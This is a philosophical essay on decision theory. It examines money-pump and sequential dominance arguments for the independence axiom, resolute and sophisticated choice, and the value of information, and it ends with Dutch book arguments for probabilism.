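An agent is dynamically consistent if, at every choice point, it carries out the plan it preferred at the start. We can't observe plans directly, so *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) tests for consistency by comparing what an agent chooses as it reaches each choice point with what it chooses when it must fix every choice before any uncertainty is resolved. The chooser takes the gamble when it decides along the way and the sure million when it decides in advance,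 so it is dynamically inconsistent.

A trader can easily exploit a chooser that ignores its later choices. Suppose the chooser holds B and can swap it for A for a fee of 0.005 in utility. It accepts, because A minus the fee is worth 0.995. If the number turns out to be between 1 and 11, the trader offers the gamble back for another 0.005, and the chooser accepts again. It has now paid twice to end up with the gamble it started with. If the number is above 11, it has paid once for $1 million that B would have given it anyway. This pump works only on agents without foresight, as does the standard pump against cycles, and Etchart-Vincent argues that it would be wrong to reject alternatives to expected utility theory because of what short-sighted agents do.

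### Paying to avoid a choice

The chooser also loses when it looks ahead. Suppose it starts with $1 million for certain. A trader will offer to swap the million for the gamble if the number is between 1 and 11. Before the draw, he offers to cancel this for a fee of 0.005 in utility. The chooser reasons backwards:

1. If it gets the later offer, it will take the gamble.
2. Refusing to pay now therefore leads to B, which is worth 0.9901.
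3. Paying leaves it with $1 million minus the fee, which is worth 0.995, so it pays.

The chooser could have kept the million for free by refusing both offers. The trader can charge any fee below 0.0099, and the chooser will pay it in every state.

This is Gustafsson's money pump for independence, with the chooser's numbers. It works on any agent that prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z in the same proportions. As a static axiom, independence only rules out this reversal. The pump also shows what the reversal costs the agent, given the same premises as the Upfront Money Pump, including separability.

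Looking ahead, usually called sophisticated choice, is thus a way to avoid broken plans but not losses. Etchart-Vincent describes it as second-best, because the agent first rules out the plans it knows it won't follow and then picks the best of the rest. In an example she takes from the economist Peter Hammond, someone would most like to drink for a while and then stop. They know they wouldn't stop, so they never start, and they may even throw their bottles away. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Thornley objected that they can still pay for what they could have kept, and its author added a note conceding the point.

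The comparison with the drinker can support either side. Throwing away the bottles is sensible, so paying the trader may be too. But the drinker is guarding against an addiction, which no one considers a model of rational preference. Anyone who defends the chooser has to say that neither its earlier nor its later preferences are at fault, even though it pays to stop itself from acting on the later ones.

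### Raiffa's argument

This pump relies on the chooser preferring the gamble to the sure million, which doesn't follow from the Allais answers alone. Someone could prefer A to B and D to C but be indifferent between the sure million and the gamble. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, avoids this problem by generalising an argument that the decision analyst Howard Raiffa published in 1968.

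Suppose a fair coin decides which Allais choice the agent faces. On heads, it can have B for free or A for a fee of 0.005. On tails, it can have C for free or D for the same fee. The agent pays in both cases because, after the fee, A is worth 0.995 against B's 0.9901, and D is worth 0.015 against C's 0.0121.

Now compare the two plans before the toss:

| Plan | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing | Fee | Chooser's value |
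|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay: A on heads, D on tails | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.300 |
| Don't pay: B on heads, C on tails | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | none | 0.305 |

The plans offer the same chances and differ only in the fee. The chooser prefers not to pay, but it will pay however the coin lands.

This result requires a dominance principle in addition to the Allais preferences. Under this principle, an agent should prefer a prospect to any other that replaces each of its outcomes with an equally likely but worse one. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle, stochastic dominance, so she can't object that the argument assumes something she rejects.

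The argument also works when the chooser foresees everything. Suppose that before the toss, the trader offers to cancel both later offers for 0.002, leaving the chooser with B on heads and C on tails. Paying is worth 0.303 and refusing is worth 0.300, so the chooser pays for a prospect it could have had for free.

### The sequential dominance argument

Gustafsson's simplest argument relies on what he calls the Principle of Prospect Guidance and uses no trader, fee or foresight. Under this principle, an agent should not follow a plan, now or at any later point it can reach, if it prefers the prospect of another available plan.

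The chooser can't satisfy this principle in the original tree. Before the draw, it prefers the prospect of taking the sure million, so it mustn't follow the plan of taking the gamble. But if it follows the plan of taking the sure million, it takes the million when it prefers the gamble. Whatever it does, it acts against its preferences at some point, so its preferences are irrational by the principle of preferential invulnerability.

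The argument needs only these two principles, but Prospect Guidance is demanding because it applies both before and after the draw. Someone who defends sticking to plans will deny that it applies after the draw. Another defender may say that the chooser's earlier and later preferences conflict, but that this isn't a mistake at either time. The money pump is a better reply to this defender, because both before and after the draw, the chooser would rather not lose the fee.

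So far, the arguments apply only to preferences that reverse. Independence is stronger, because it also forbids an agent from preferring X to Y but being indifferent when both are mixed with Z. To show that the difference matters, Gustafsson invents a theory with good, neutral and cancelling outcomes. A prospect's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the result is negative. An agent that follows this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if each is mixed with an even chance of a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero and the agent is indifferent. Its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they never reverse, but they don't fit expected utility theory.

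Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with Z. Gustafsson rules out this indifference by turning it into a reversal. Take a slightly worse version of X that the agent still prefers to Y. By dominance, mixing this version with Z is worse than mixing X with Z, so by transitivity that mixture is also worse than the mixture of Y and Z. The agent therefore prefers the worse version of X to Y but has the opposite preference between their mixtures with Z, so the argument against reversals applies.

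This step requires transitivity and a slightly stronger dominance principle. Gustafsson also uses completeness to rule out gaps between the mixtures, though in the 2020 paper he doubted that sequential dominance arguments could establish completeness. The full argument for independence therefore depends on the disputed argument against gaps. Gaps don't have to be ruled out for the argument against the chooser to work, because the chooser's preferences reverse.

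### Hammond's theorem

Instead of constructing a tree in which an agent loses, Hammond proved in 1988 that certain conditions on choosing in trees imply independence. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives a plain-language account of the theorem, written by the language model Claude Opus 5, which Hammond called "a very good summary". The theorem concerns rules that identify at least one acceptable option at every choice point. Three premises do most of the work:

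- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: the rule recommends the same options at a choice point as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite tree with the relevant kinds of consequences.

A rule satisfies these premises exactly when it maximises a family of complete and transitive rankings that obey independence and a restricted form of the sure-thing principle. If small changes in the odds also can't make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the rule must maximise expected utility. The rule must also assign probabilities to uncertain states if we add some technical assumptions and the premise that the state of the world shouldn't affect a choice when it has no bearing on what the agent receives.

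The step to independence is short:

1. Suppose the rule selects X over Y in a direct choice.
2. By consistency, it also selects X if the agent has to get through a chance event first, with Z as the result if the event goes the other way.
3. In another tree, the agent chooses before the chance event between a mixture of X and Z and a mixture of Y and Z. The same consequences are achievable, so by consequentialism the rule selects the mixture with X.

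The chooser violates step 3, because it takes the gamble if it chooses after the draw and the sure million if it has to commit beforehand. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), by the philosopher Edward McClennen, quotes Hammond as saying that the structure of the tree must be irrelevant to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. This premise is what the theorem adds to the static axiom. It explains why someone might accept independence, but it doesn't identify a loss the chooser would regret. Anyone who thinks it matters whether the chooser commits before or after the draw has a reason to reject the premise.

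The theorem also gives weaker support for completeness than it seems to. The setup requires the rule to permit at least one option at every choice point, and if the rule permits either of two options, the theorem treats them as equally good. But an agent with a preferential gap between the two, which picks one arbitrarily, would behave in the same way. In a comment on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that the result shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete, and Grilo agreed.

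Etchart-Vincent restates Hammond's result in a way that makes it easier to see how to avoid the conclusion. Suppose an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and satisfies decision-tree separability, which many authors call consequentialism. Suppose it also accepts reduction, meaning that it cares only about the overall chance of each outcome, not the number of stages involved. It is then dynamically consistent exactly when it satisfies independence. If it violates independence, it must therefore give up separability, reduction or dynamic consistency.

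Sophisticated choosers give up dynamic consistency. Some economists have explored giving up reduction instead, and people often violate it in experiments. Etchart-Vincent's main worry is that without reduction it is hard to calculate with probabilities in a tree. The rank-dependent chooser can't give up reduction, because V assigns the same value to any two lotteries with the same overall chances.

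### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina gave up separability. In his 1989 example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either of them outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. Her refusal seems reasonable, but she is taking account of a part of the decision tree that she can no longer reach.

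Machina thinks agents that violate independence should do the same with risks. After learning that the number is between 1 and 11, the chooser would still count the 0.89 chance of $1 million it had before the draw. It would therefore value the sure million at 1 and the gamble at 0.9901, as it did when it made the plan. It would take the sure million and have no reason to pay the trader.

But its choice would then depend on prizes it can no longer get. Two such agents could face the same choice between the sure million and the gamble. The first has just missed a 0.89 chance of $1 million, so it takes the sure million. The second has just escaped a 0.89 chance of nothing. It values its options at 0.0121 and 0.02, as in the choice between C and D, so it takes the gamble. They have the same options and the same utilities, and neither has received anything yet. Each agent would also have to decide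 how far back to count, because if a risk from a minute ago matters, a lottery ticket from childhood might too.

Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that the mother violates one of two consequentialist assumptions, because either she lets something irrelevant to her values determine her choice or she isn't looking only at what lies ahead. He also considers whether redescribing the outcomes could save both assumptions. If "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", the mother can look only ahead and still refuse to toss again. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* similarly suggests that if someone cares what another player would have done at a point the game never reached, we can include that hypothetical action in the consequences.

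Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why someone might have such concerns. They hold that chances are valuable in themselves, and suggest that a 50% chance of a good is often worth more than half as much as the good itself. This would explain why people prefer to toss a coin for something that only one of two people can have. In their view, valuing chances this way can justify violating both reduction and separability, even for agents who look ahead.

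This defence seems to work better for the mother than for the chooser. She wants to treat her children fairly, and the chance she gave Benjamin is part of how she treated him. By stipulation, the chooser's final outcomes include only the prizes, so having had a chance of $1 million that it did not win gives it nothing it cares about. It could use the same defence only if it also cared about the risks it had taken.

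### Sticking to the plan

McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which the agent adopts the plan it prefers at the start and carries it out even if its later preferences, taken alone, favour something else. A resolute chooser takes the sure million after the draw and refuses to pay the trader beforehand. This raises the question of what the agent is thinking when the gamble is available.

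Gustafsson considers several answers. One is that the agent might act against its preferences, taking the sure million although it would rather have the gamble. He thinks this is irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. A defender might reply that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. That was a reason before the draw, when the alternative was worth 0.9901, but after the draw the alternative is worth 1.653.

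The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants the gamble. As with cyclic preferences, this would stop the trader without justifying the preferences the agent gave up. Changing preferences is also an option that the original tree didn't include. If we add it, we can suppose that the change itself lowers the agent's utility by 0.02. Changing preferences and keeping the million is then worth 0.98, which is less than the 0.995 the agent gets by paying the trader.

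Some versions of resolute choice say that an agent who has adopted a plan can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible because people can usually break their plans. And if adopting a plan does remove later options, then adopting it is itself a further option, which could have drawbacks.

Finally, the chooser might care about keeping to its plans. If this is a separate, higher-order desire, Gustafsson says it should already count towards the chooser's overall preferences. If keeping to the plan is part of the outcome, the chooser now prefers "the sure million, having kept to the plan" to "the gamble, having broken it". Gustafsson questions why it would care about this, since its reasons for the plan no longer apply and he thinks a past decision isn't in itself a reason to stick to it. The milder rule that protects agents with gaps doesn't help here, because the chooser prefers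 the gamble.

The argument against changing one's preferences is convincing, but the other arguments are easier to resist. Many people value following through on their decisions, and calling this irrational again goes beyond a purely formal theory. His objection to acting against one's preferences also assumes that the preferences that matter at the choice point are those between the remaining options. McClennen's supporters can reply that the agent's preferences between whole plans take priority.

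### Choosing whole policies

*On The Independence Axiom* defends an agent of this kind and recommends keeping dynamic consistency while giving up separability. When Thornley raised Gustafsson's objections in the comments, the post's author replied that the agent's preferences had always been about the whole course of events, so it neither acts against them nor changes them when it follows its plan.

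The post's example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme that evaluates gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. Commenters doubted that the example supports the argument. One pointed out that any dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plan, including one that satisfies independence. To show that separability fails, the author would need a case in which evaluating the options afresh would break the plan. The rank-dependent chooser is a clearer example, because it does break its plan when it evaluates the options afresh.

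The same commenter pointed out that an agent that gives up separability takes an option at the choice point that satisfies its preferences less well than another it could have had. If money pumps are bad because they leave an agent worse off than it needed to be, it seems odd to accept a choice that does the same. A supporter of whole policies can reply that the agent is worse off only by a standard it rejects, but then we can no longer use the gamble's value of 1.653 to decide what the agent should do.

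The post also relies on a comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who thinks expected utility maximisation is a mistake. He argues that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents who observe something stop caring about what would have happened had they observed something else. An updateless agent instead chooses the best policy for responding to all possible observations and then follows it. *On Money-Pump Arguments* takes this idea to show that separability is false, because an agent must reject it to succeed in some decision problems.

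In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that would pay gains $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, though, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. An agent that considers only the outcomes still possible will refuse, and will therefore get nothing on heads.

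This is a serious challenge to separability as a universal requirement, but it doesn't directly help the chooser. The predictor pays on heads because of what the agent would do on tails. In the chooser's tree, no one's behaviour depends on the chooser's policy, and the prize when the number is above 11 is the same whatever the chooser plans to do if it is 11 or below. One could accept that an agent should pay the predictor and still apply separability to ordinary lotteries.

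Choosing whole policies is also compatible with maximising expected utility. Paying the predictor, for example, looks attractive as a policy because of its average result. In a 2012 post that *On The Independence Axiom* criticises, Benja Fallenstein defended independence by imagining an ideal reasoner who chooses a complete plan for every situation. She argued that an option should already seem more attractive if one result of an experiment would make it more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive. This is close to event-wise dominance, which the chooser rejects. So an agent that chooses whole policies can satisfy independence or violate it. Rejecting separability removes a premise from the case against the chooser, but it doesn't give a reason to square probabilities.

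### Good's theorem

Broken plans also affect the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. Let s stand for what the agent might learn and a for the options. Then

Σₛ P(s) maxₐ E[u(a) | s] ≥ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) E[u(a) | s].

The left side is the expected value of learning s and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because, whichever s the agent learns, the option that is then best is at least as good as any it could have fixed in advance, and this ordering is preserved when we average over s.

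For example, suppose a ball is equally likely to be red or blue. An agent can bet on either colour, with a utility of 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or decline to bet and get 6. Each bet has an expected utility of 5, so without information the agent declines. If it can look at the ball first, it gets 10. If it can ask a witness who is right 70% of the time, betting on the witness's answer has an expected utility of 7. If the witness is right only 55% of the time, that falls to 5.5, so the agent ignores the answer and still gets 6.

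The theorem assumes that the information is free and doesn't change the outcomes. It also assumes that the agent expects to revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't apply to agents that don't maximise expected utility.

### What the chooser would rather not know

Suppose the chooser must choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell it first whether the number is between 1 and 11. Without this information, it takes A, which is worth 1. With the information, it takes the gamble if the number is between 1 and 11, and gets $1 million otherwise. Together these outcomes amount to B, which is worth 0.9901. The chooser would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 in utility to avoid the information. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take B either way, so it wouldn't mind being told.

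In 1988, the psychologist and economist Peter Wakker connected violations of expected utility theory to the avoidance of information. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z. Any such reversal is enough to make the agent avoid information if it looks ahead and satisfies separability. When it has to choose between the mixtures, it won't want to know beforehand whether it will get Z, because if it learns that it won't, it will switch to X. The argument relies on the same premises about later choices as the money pump. A resolute chooser would be willing to find out, and would still take Y if it learned that it wouldn't get Z.

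The chooser would still want to learn the exact number. It would then take A on the number 1 and B on 2 to 11, and get $1 million on any other number. This would guarantee it at least $1 million and give it a 0.10 chance of $5 million, a prospect it values at 1.01. It would give up as much as 0.01 to learn the number. Learning everything can't hurt the chooser, because the best option in each state is at least as good there as any option it would have chosen in advance. Partial information can hurt it by leading it to take a risk it had planned to avoid.

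Buchak defends agents that refuse such information. She argues that even true evidence can mislead an agent into choosing an option that turns out worse than the one it would have chosen without the evidence. If the chooser learns that the number is between 1 and 11, it takes the gamble, and if the number is 1, it gets nothing instead of $1 million. Someone who gives extra weight to bad results can reasonably give extra weight to this one.

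This explains the refusal but doesn't fully answer the criticism. The chooser has no doubts about the evidence and knows exactly how probable each number would be after the news. It wants to avoid its own response to the news, even though it will consider that response correct at the time. Buchak can say that a risk-averse agent should expect to judge its options differently from different positions, but critics will say that the agent is paying to keep itself from making what it will then consider the right choice.

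People sometimes avoid information for better reasons. Bradley and Stefánsson note that someone who wants a fair coin toss to decide who gets a good will also want to avoid some information. If she learned the result before committing to the toss, choosing to use the coin would just be picking the winner, so her ignorance is part of what makes the procedure fair. Again, this defence depends on caring about more than the prizes.

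### Which contingencies the agent plans for

*Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill 2013) defends a different group of agents, who avoid bets with unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg made this attitude famous in 1961 with bets on coloured balls. In Hill's version, an investor in a company that is testing a drug knows that the chance of regular performance is 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad.

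| Position | Regular | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $10 million | nothing | $10 million |
| g₁ | nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| f₂ | $10 million | nothing | nothing |
| g₂ | nothing | $10 million | nothing |

She prefers g₁ to f₁ and f₂ to g₂ because g₁ and f₂ give her known chances of winning, 2/3 and 1/3. On one theory that allows these preferences, a position's value is its lowest expected utility over the probabilities she considers possible. If each $1 million gives one unit of utility, g₁ is worth 20/3 and f₁ 10/3, while f₂ is worth 10/3 and g₂ nothing. But f₁ and g₁ pay the same if performance is bad, and so do f₂ and g₂, so her preferences violate Savage's P2. Gustafsson argues that his version of Raiffa's argument also works against these preferences.

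The usual objection to the investor is that she can't stick to both preferences if she learns that performance isn't bad, because the choice between f₁ and g₁ is then identical to the choice between f₂ and g₂. Separability requires her to choose the same way in both, so she breaks one of her plans.

Hill replies that this assumes she expected to learn exactly whether performance is bad. She may have thought that the company might say nothing. Her initial preference for g₁ would then agree with what she would choose if she learned nothing, even if she would choose f₁ after learning that performance isn't bad. In his view, her preferences need to be consistent only across the contingencies she actually plans for. He also proves that if she plans for exactly the report in the objection, consistency requires her initial beliefs to have a special form that doesn't produce Ellsberg's preferences.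 So if she is consistent and has those preferences, she must have been planning for something else.

*The Price of Relearning* (2026) likewise finds that consistency under unknown probabilities places strict conditions on an agent's beliefs. It compares an agent that commits to a plan at the start, one that works backwards through the decision tree, and one that chooses afresh at each point. These approaches agree for every bounded set of payoffs only if the agent's beliefs meet two separate conditions. Roughly, one concerns how beliefs at a single time fit together, and the other how they relate to later beliefs. An agent that violates these conditions can still behave consistently in a particular tree, for instance when one action is much better than the others.

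Hill also argues that agents who follow his approach refuse information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected to get. In that case, the information isn't really free.

This is a good reply to critics who assume that an agent plans for the same contingencies they do. It is less useful to the rank-dependent chooser, which knows every probability and offer in its tree. Its preference between A and B depends only on the chances of the prizes, so it can't adjust that preference to fit what it expects to learn. And when it pays not to hear whether the number is between 1 and 11, it doesn't miss any other news it was expecting.

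## Degrees of belief: sure-loss bets and guaranteed inaccuracy

The rank-dependent chooser knows the exact probability of every outcome. Agents who don't know the probabilities have to rely on credences, numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly they believe something. Probabilism is the view that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. The older argument for it is that credences that break these laws can lead an agent to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. A newer argument is that, for any credences that break the laws, there are others that would be closer to the truth whatever happens.

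### A sure loss from two bets

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.51 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.51 that it won't. If credences fix prices, this person will pay $0.51 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.51 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bets cost $1.02 together and exactly one of them pays, so the person loses $0.02 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology. If both credences were 0.49, the person would sell the two bets for $0.98 and have to pay out $1.

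The Dutch book theorem covers every violation of these laws:

- Every credence is between 0 and 1.
- The credence in a logical truth is 1.
- If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

Suppose an agent will buy or sell a bet on any claim at a price equal to its credence times the stake. According to the theorem, if its credences break any of the laws, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. The proof shows how to construct such a set for each law. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth will sell a $1 bet on it for $0.90, and must then pay out $1. For the third law, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that Ann will win a race, 0.3 that Ben will, and 0.5 that one of them will. A bookie sells it separate $1 bets on Ann and Ben for $0.60 in total, and buys from it a $1 bet on "Ann or Ben" for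 $0.50. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel out, so the agent loses $0.10.

The theorem alone gives no reason to obey the laws, because agents who obey them might be just as easy to exploit. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently ruled this out in 1955 by proving the converse: if an agent's credences obey the laws, no set of bets at its prices guarantees a loss. This holds because every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, so any finite set of them does too, whereas a set that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value.

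Whether the converse holds depends on what counts as a sure loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main article *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, "nothing is both red and green all over" isn't a truth of logic, so the laws above permit a credence of 0.9 in it. But someone who sells a bet on it at that price is certain to lose. We can avoid this by extending the second law to all necessary truths, or by counting only losses that a bookie could inflict by a mechanical recipe.

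### From credences to bets

Real people with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 might never bet. The blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) argues that no account of the link between credences and betting makes the Dutch book argument work. Its example is Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. If he buys a £100 bet that she is both for £50 and sells a £100 bet that she is an astrophysicist for £40, he loses at least £10.

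If having a credence necessarily included a willingness to bet, Joachim's loss would show that his credences are faulty. But he could have the feelings and expectations that normally go with a credence of 0.6 and still refuse the bet. If credences only make the bets very likely, the loss may be rare. Someone with credences of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is true, is sure to lose only if they take all 1,000 bets. If each credence has an independent 99% chance of leading to its bet, they will take them all about once in 23,000 times. The fault might also lie in how the agent responds to the credences, just as we wouldn't call it irrational to fall in love if doing so made someone eat mud for a week.

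Perhaps, then, Joachim's credences make it rational for him to accept the bets. The post calls this version self-defeating, because if his credences are irrational, he should correct them before he bets, and the corrected credences won't make it rational to accept a sure loss. This objection seems too quick. A defender can suppose that the credences are rational, infer that Joachim should accept the bets, and reject the supposition because it can't be rational to accept a sure loss. This argument requires the link between credences and bets to hold only when the credences are rational.

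A weaker version of the link, in which each credence gives Joachim some reason to accept its bet, doesn't help. Believing that a car is two years old is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles is a reason to sell it for £500. Someone who acted on the first reason and then the second would lose £4,500, yet there is nothing wrong with holding both beliefs.

The price someone will pay for a bet also depends on what money is worth to them. Few people with a credence of 0.51 in rain would pay $510,000 for a bet that returns $1 million if it rains, and refusing needn't be irrational. De Finetti, an Italian statistician who developed the argument in the 1930s, therefore kept the stakes small. Frank Ramsey, who had mentioned the argument in 1926, noted that people may also not want to bother with very small bets. The usual solution is to imagine bets with stakes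 and prizes in units of utility, so that each extra unit is worth the same to the agent.

Even then, an agent may accept two bets separately but not together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for a chance to buy a magazine, but if he took both he might have to walk home. Stating the stakes in utility instead of money removes this problem for an expected utility maximiser, because expected utilities add up, but not for the rank-dependent chooser. For that chooser, a bet that yields one unit of utility if a fair coin lands heads is worth 0.25, and so is the same bet on tails, but the two together are worth 1 because they guarantee one unit. The assumption that acceptable bets remain acceptable as a package therefore excludes some attitudes to risk.

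### Sure gains and forced bets

The person with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 would also sell both bets for $1.02 and pay out only $1, which guarantees a gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability, the possibility of a sure gain seems an equally good reason to break them.

Hájek's own solution is to consider favourable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will pay $0.49 for each bet and gain $0.02 whatever happens. Agents that obey the laws can therefore have sure gains too, but only those that break them are open to sure losses. This restores the difference between the two kinds of agent, but an agent that expects to meet only generous bookies still has no practical reason to change its credences.

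Some defenders imagine that the agent must post prices for bets and let an opponent choose the stakes and sides. This makes it prudent to post prices that obey the laws of probability, provided the opponent is trying to win. But the agent's best prices may then differ from its credences. Suppose it knows that a complicated formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but has no idea which. If it posts a price of one half, an opponent who knows the answer can make it lose for sure. It may do better to guess and post 0 or 1, though its evidence supports neither certainty.

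The same case raises a doubt about the second law. That law requires a credence of 1 in the formula if it is a logical truth, whether or not anyone has proved it. But a mathematician who is only 80% confident in an unproved theorem may be responding well to the evidence. Defenders usually answer that the laws describe an ideal reasoner, which leaves it unclear how much they require of anyone else.

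### The loss as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders say that sure-loss arguments are meant to reveal inconsistent valuations, not to warn about losing money. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The two rain bets together guarantee $1 and are worth $1 when described that way, but the agent's prices for the separate bets add up to $1.02. The philosopher Brian Skyrms likewise treats the laws as conditions for valuing a betting arrangement the same way however it is described.

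Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that, on the sure-loss argument, the fault lies in the agent's preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti could accept that because they defined credences by betting behaviour, but few philosophers still define mental states this way. An agent with beliefs but no preferences would never bet, yet its beliefs would still be flawed if it were more confident of P than of "P or Q".

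Christensen proposes instead that credences "sanction" certain odds as fair, other things being equal. A credence of 2/3 sanctions odds of two to one, whether or not the agent wants to bet. If a set of beliefs sanctions odds that anyone could turn into a sure loss without knowing more about the world, the beliefs themselves are defective. He presents this as intuitive support for treating the probability laws as a logic of partial belief, and doesn't claim it is a proof.

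The bus fare remains a difficulty, since credences might justify each of two bets but not the pair. In 2004 Christensen restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if beliefs that violate the laws are defective in a simple agent, they are defective in everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the sure loss reveals a defect in the combination of the agent's beliefs and preferences, and that the same beliefs might be harmless when combined with different preferences.

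A related version by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identifies a credence with the odds the agent considers fair, meaning odds that give neither side an advantage. They hoped to explain advantage without mentioning preference or utility, but Patrick Maher argued that they failed. His criticism is hard to avoid, because whether $510 is a fair price for a 0.51 chance of $1,000 depends on what the money is worth to the people involved. Their definition also misdescribes the agent with the unproved formula, who has a credence of one half but knows that even odds can't be fair.

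In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss describes a decision rule under which credences that aren't probabilities don't lead to a loss. The rule replaces the squared probability in the chooser's formula with the agent's credence that the payoff will be at least a given amount. The credences must be 0 for an impossibility, 1 for a certainty, and never higher for a claim than for something that follows from it.

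Suppose an agent that uses this rule has a credence of 0.25 in heads, 0.25 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". These credences violate the third law. In a standard Dutch book, the bookie would buy a bet on each side for 0.25, but this agent won't sell at that price. To value selling a unit bet on heads, it starts from the worst outcome, paying out one unit, and gives only 0.25 weight to avoiding that payout on tails. It therefore asks for at least 0.75. Pruss states that such agents escape every Dutch book. Probabilists can still call 0.25 a strange credence in heads, but they need an argument other than a sure loss. The example also favours the view that a Dutch book exposes beliefs only together with a way of valuing options.

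### Bets before and after learning

The book against 0.51 and 0.51 concerns credences held at one time, but a book can also be made against the way an agent plans to change its credences. The usual rule for changing them is conditionalization. When an agent learns exactly that T is true, its new credence in S should equal its old conditional credence in S given T, which is its old credence in "S and T" divided by its old credence in T. David Lewis devised a book against agents who plan to update differently, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

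In the encyclopedia supplement's example, an agent has a credence of 1/5 in T and 1/10 in "S and T", so its credence in S given T is 1/2. It is about to learn whether T is true, and plans to raise its credence in S to 0.6 if it is. The bookie arranges these bets:

1. Before the news, the agent pays $0.02 for a bet that pays $0.10 if T is true.
2. Also before the news, the agent sells a $1 bet on S for $0.50. If T is false, the parties cancel this bet and return the money.
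3. If T turns out to be true, the agent pays $0.60 for a $1 bet on S.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T is false | −$0.02 | cancelled | not offered | −$0.02 |
| T and S are true | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| T is true, S is false | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

If T is true, the agent sells a bet for $0.50 and buys it back for $0.60. The first bet only spreads this loss so that the agent also loses if T is false. Each bet looks fair to the agent at the time.

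The bookie has to know in advance which way the agent will depart from the rule in order to decide whether to buy or sell the early bets. The book therefore works only against someone who has settled on a different rule, or who at least gives a definite probability to changing their credence in a particular way. Someone who waits for the news and then forms a new opinion without a prior plan is safe from it, so, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, the book doesn't show that agents must conditionalize.

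Skyrms and the philosopher Brad Armendt say that the credences and updating rule the agent has at the start are inconsistent with each other. Christensen replies that a rule for changing beliefs is different from a present willingness to bet. He imagines that if he heard a friend was trying to quit smoking, the news would move him and he would become confident that the friend would succeed. He may still be unwilling now to bet that the friend will succeed if he tries.

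A similar book also seems to prove too much, because it works against anyone who violates Reflection, the principle that your credence in a claim, given that you will later have credence r in it, should be r now. Someone who remembers eating spaghetti last night should be almost certain that they did, even on the assumption that in a year they will have forgotten the meal and think it only 10% likely. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock says a book does not show that an agent is irrational if the bookie relies on knowledge the agent lacks, and a forgetful agent may have lost track of the earlier bets.

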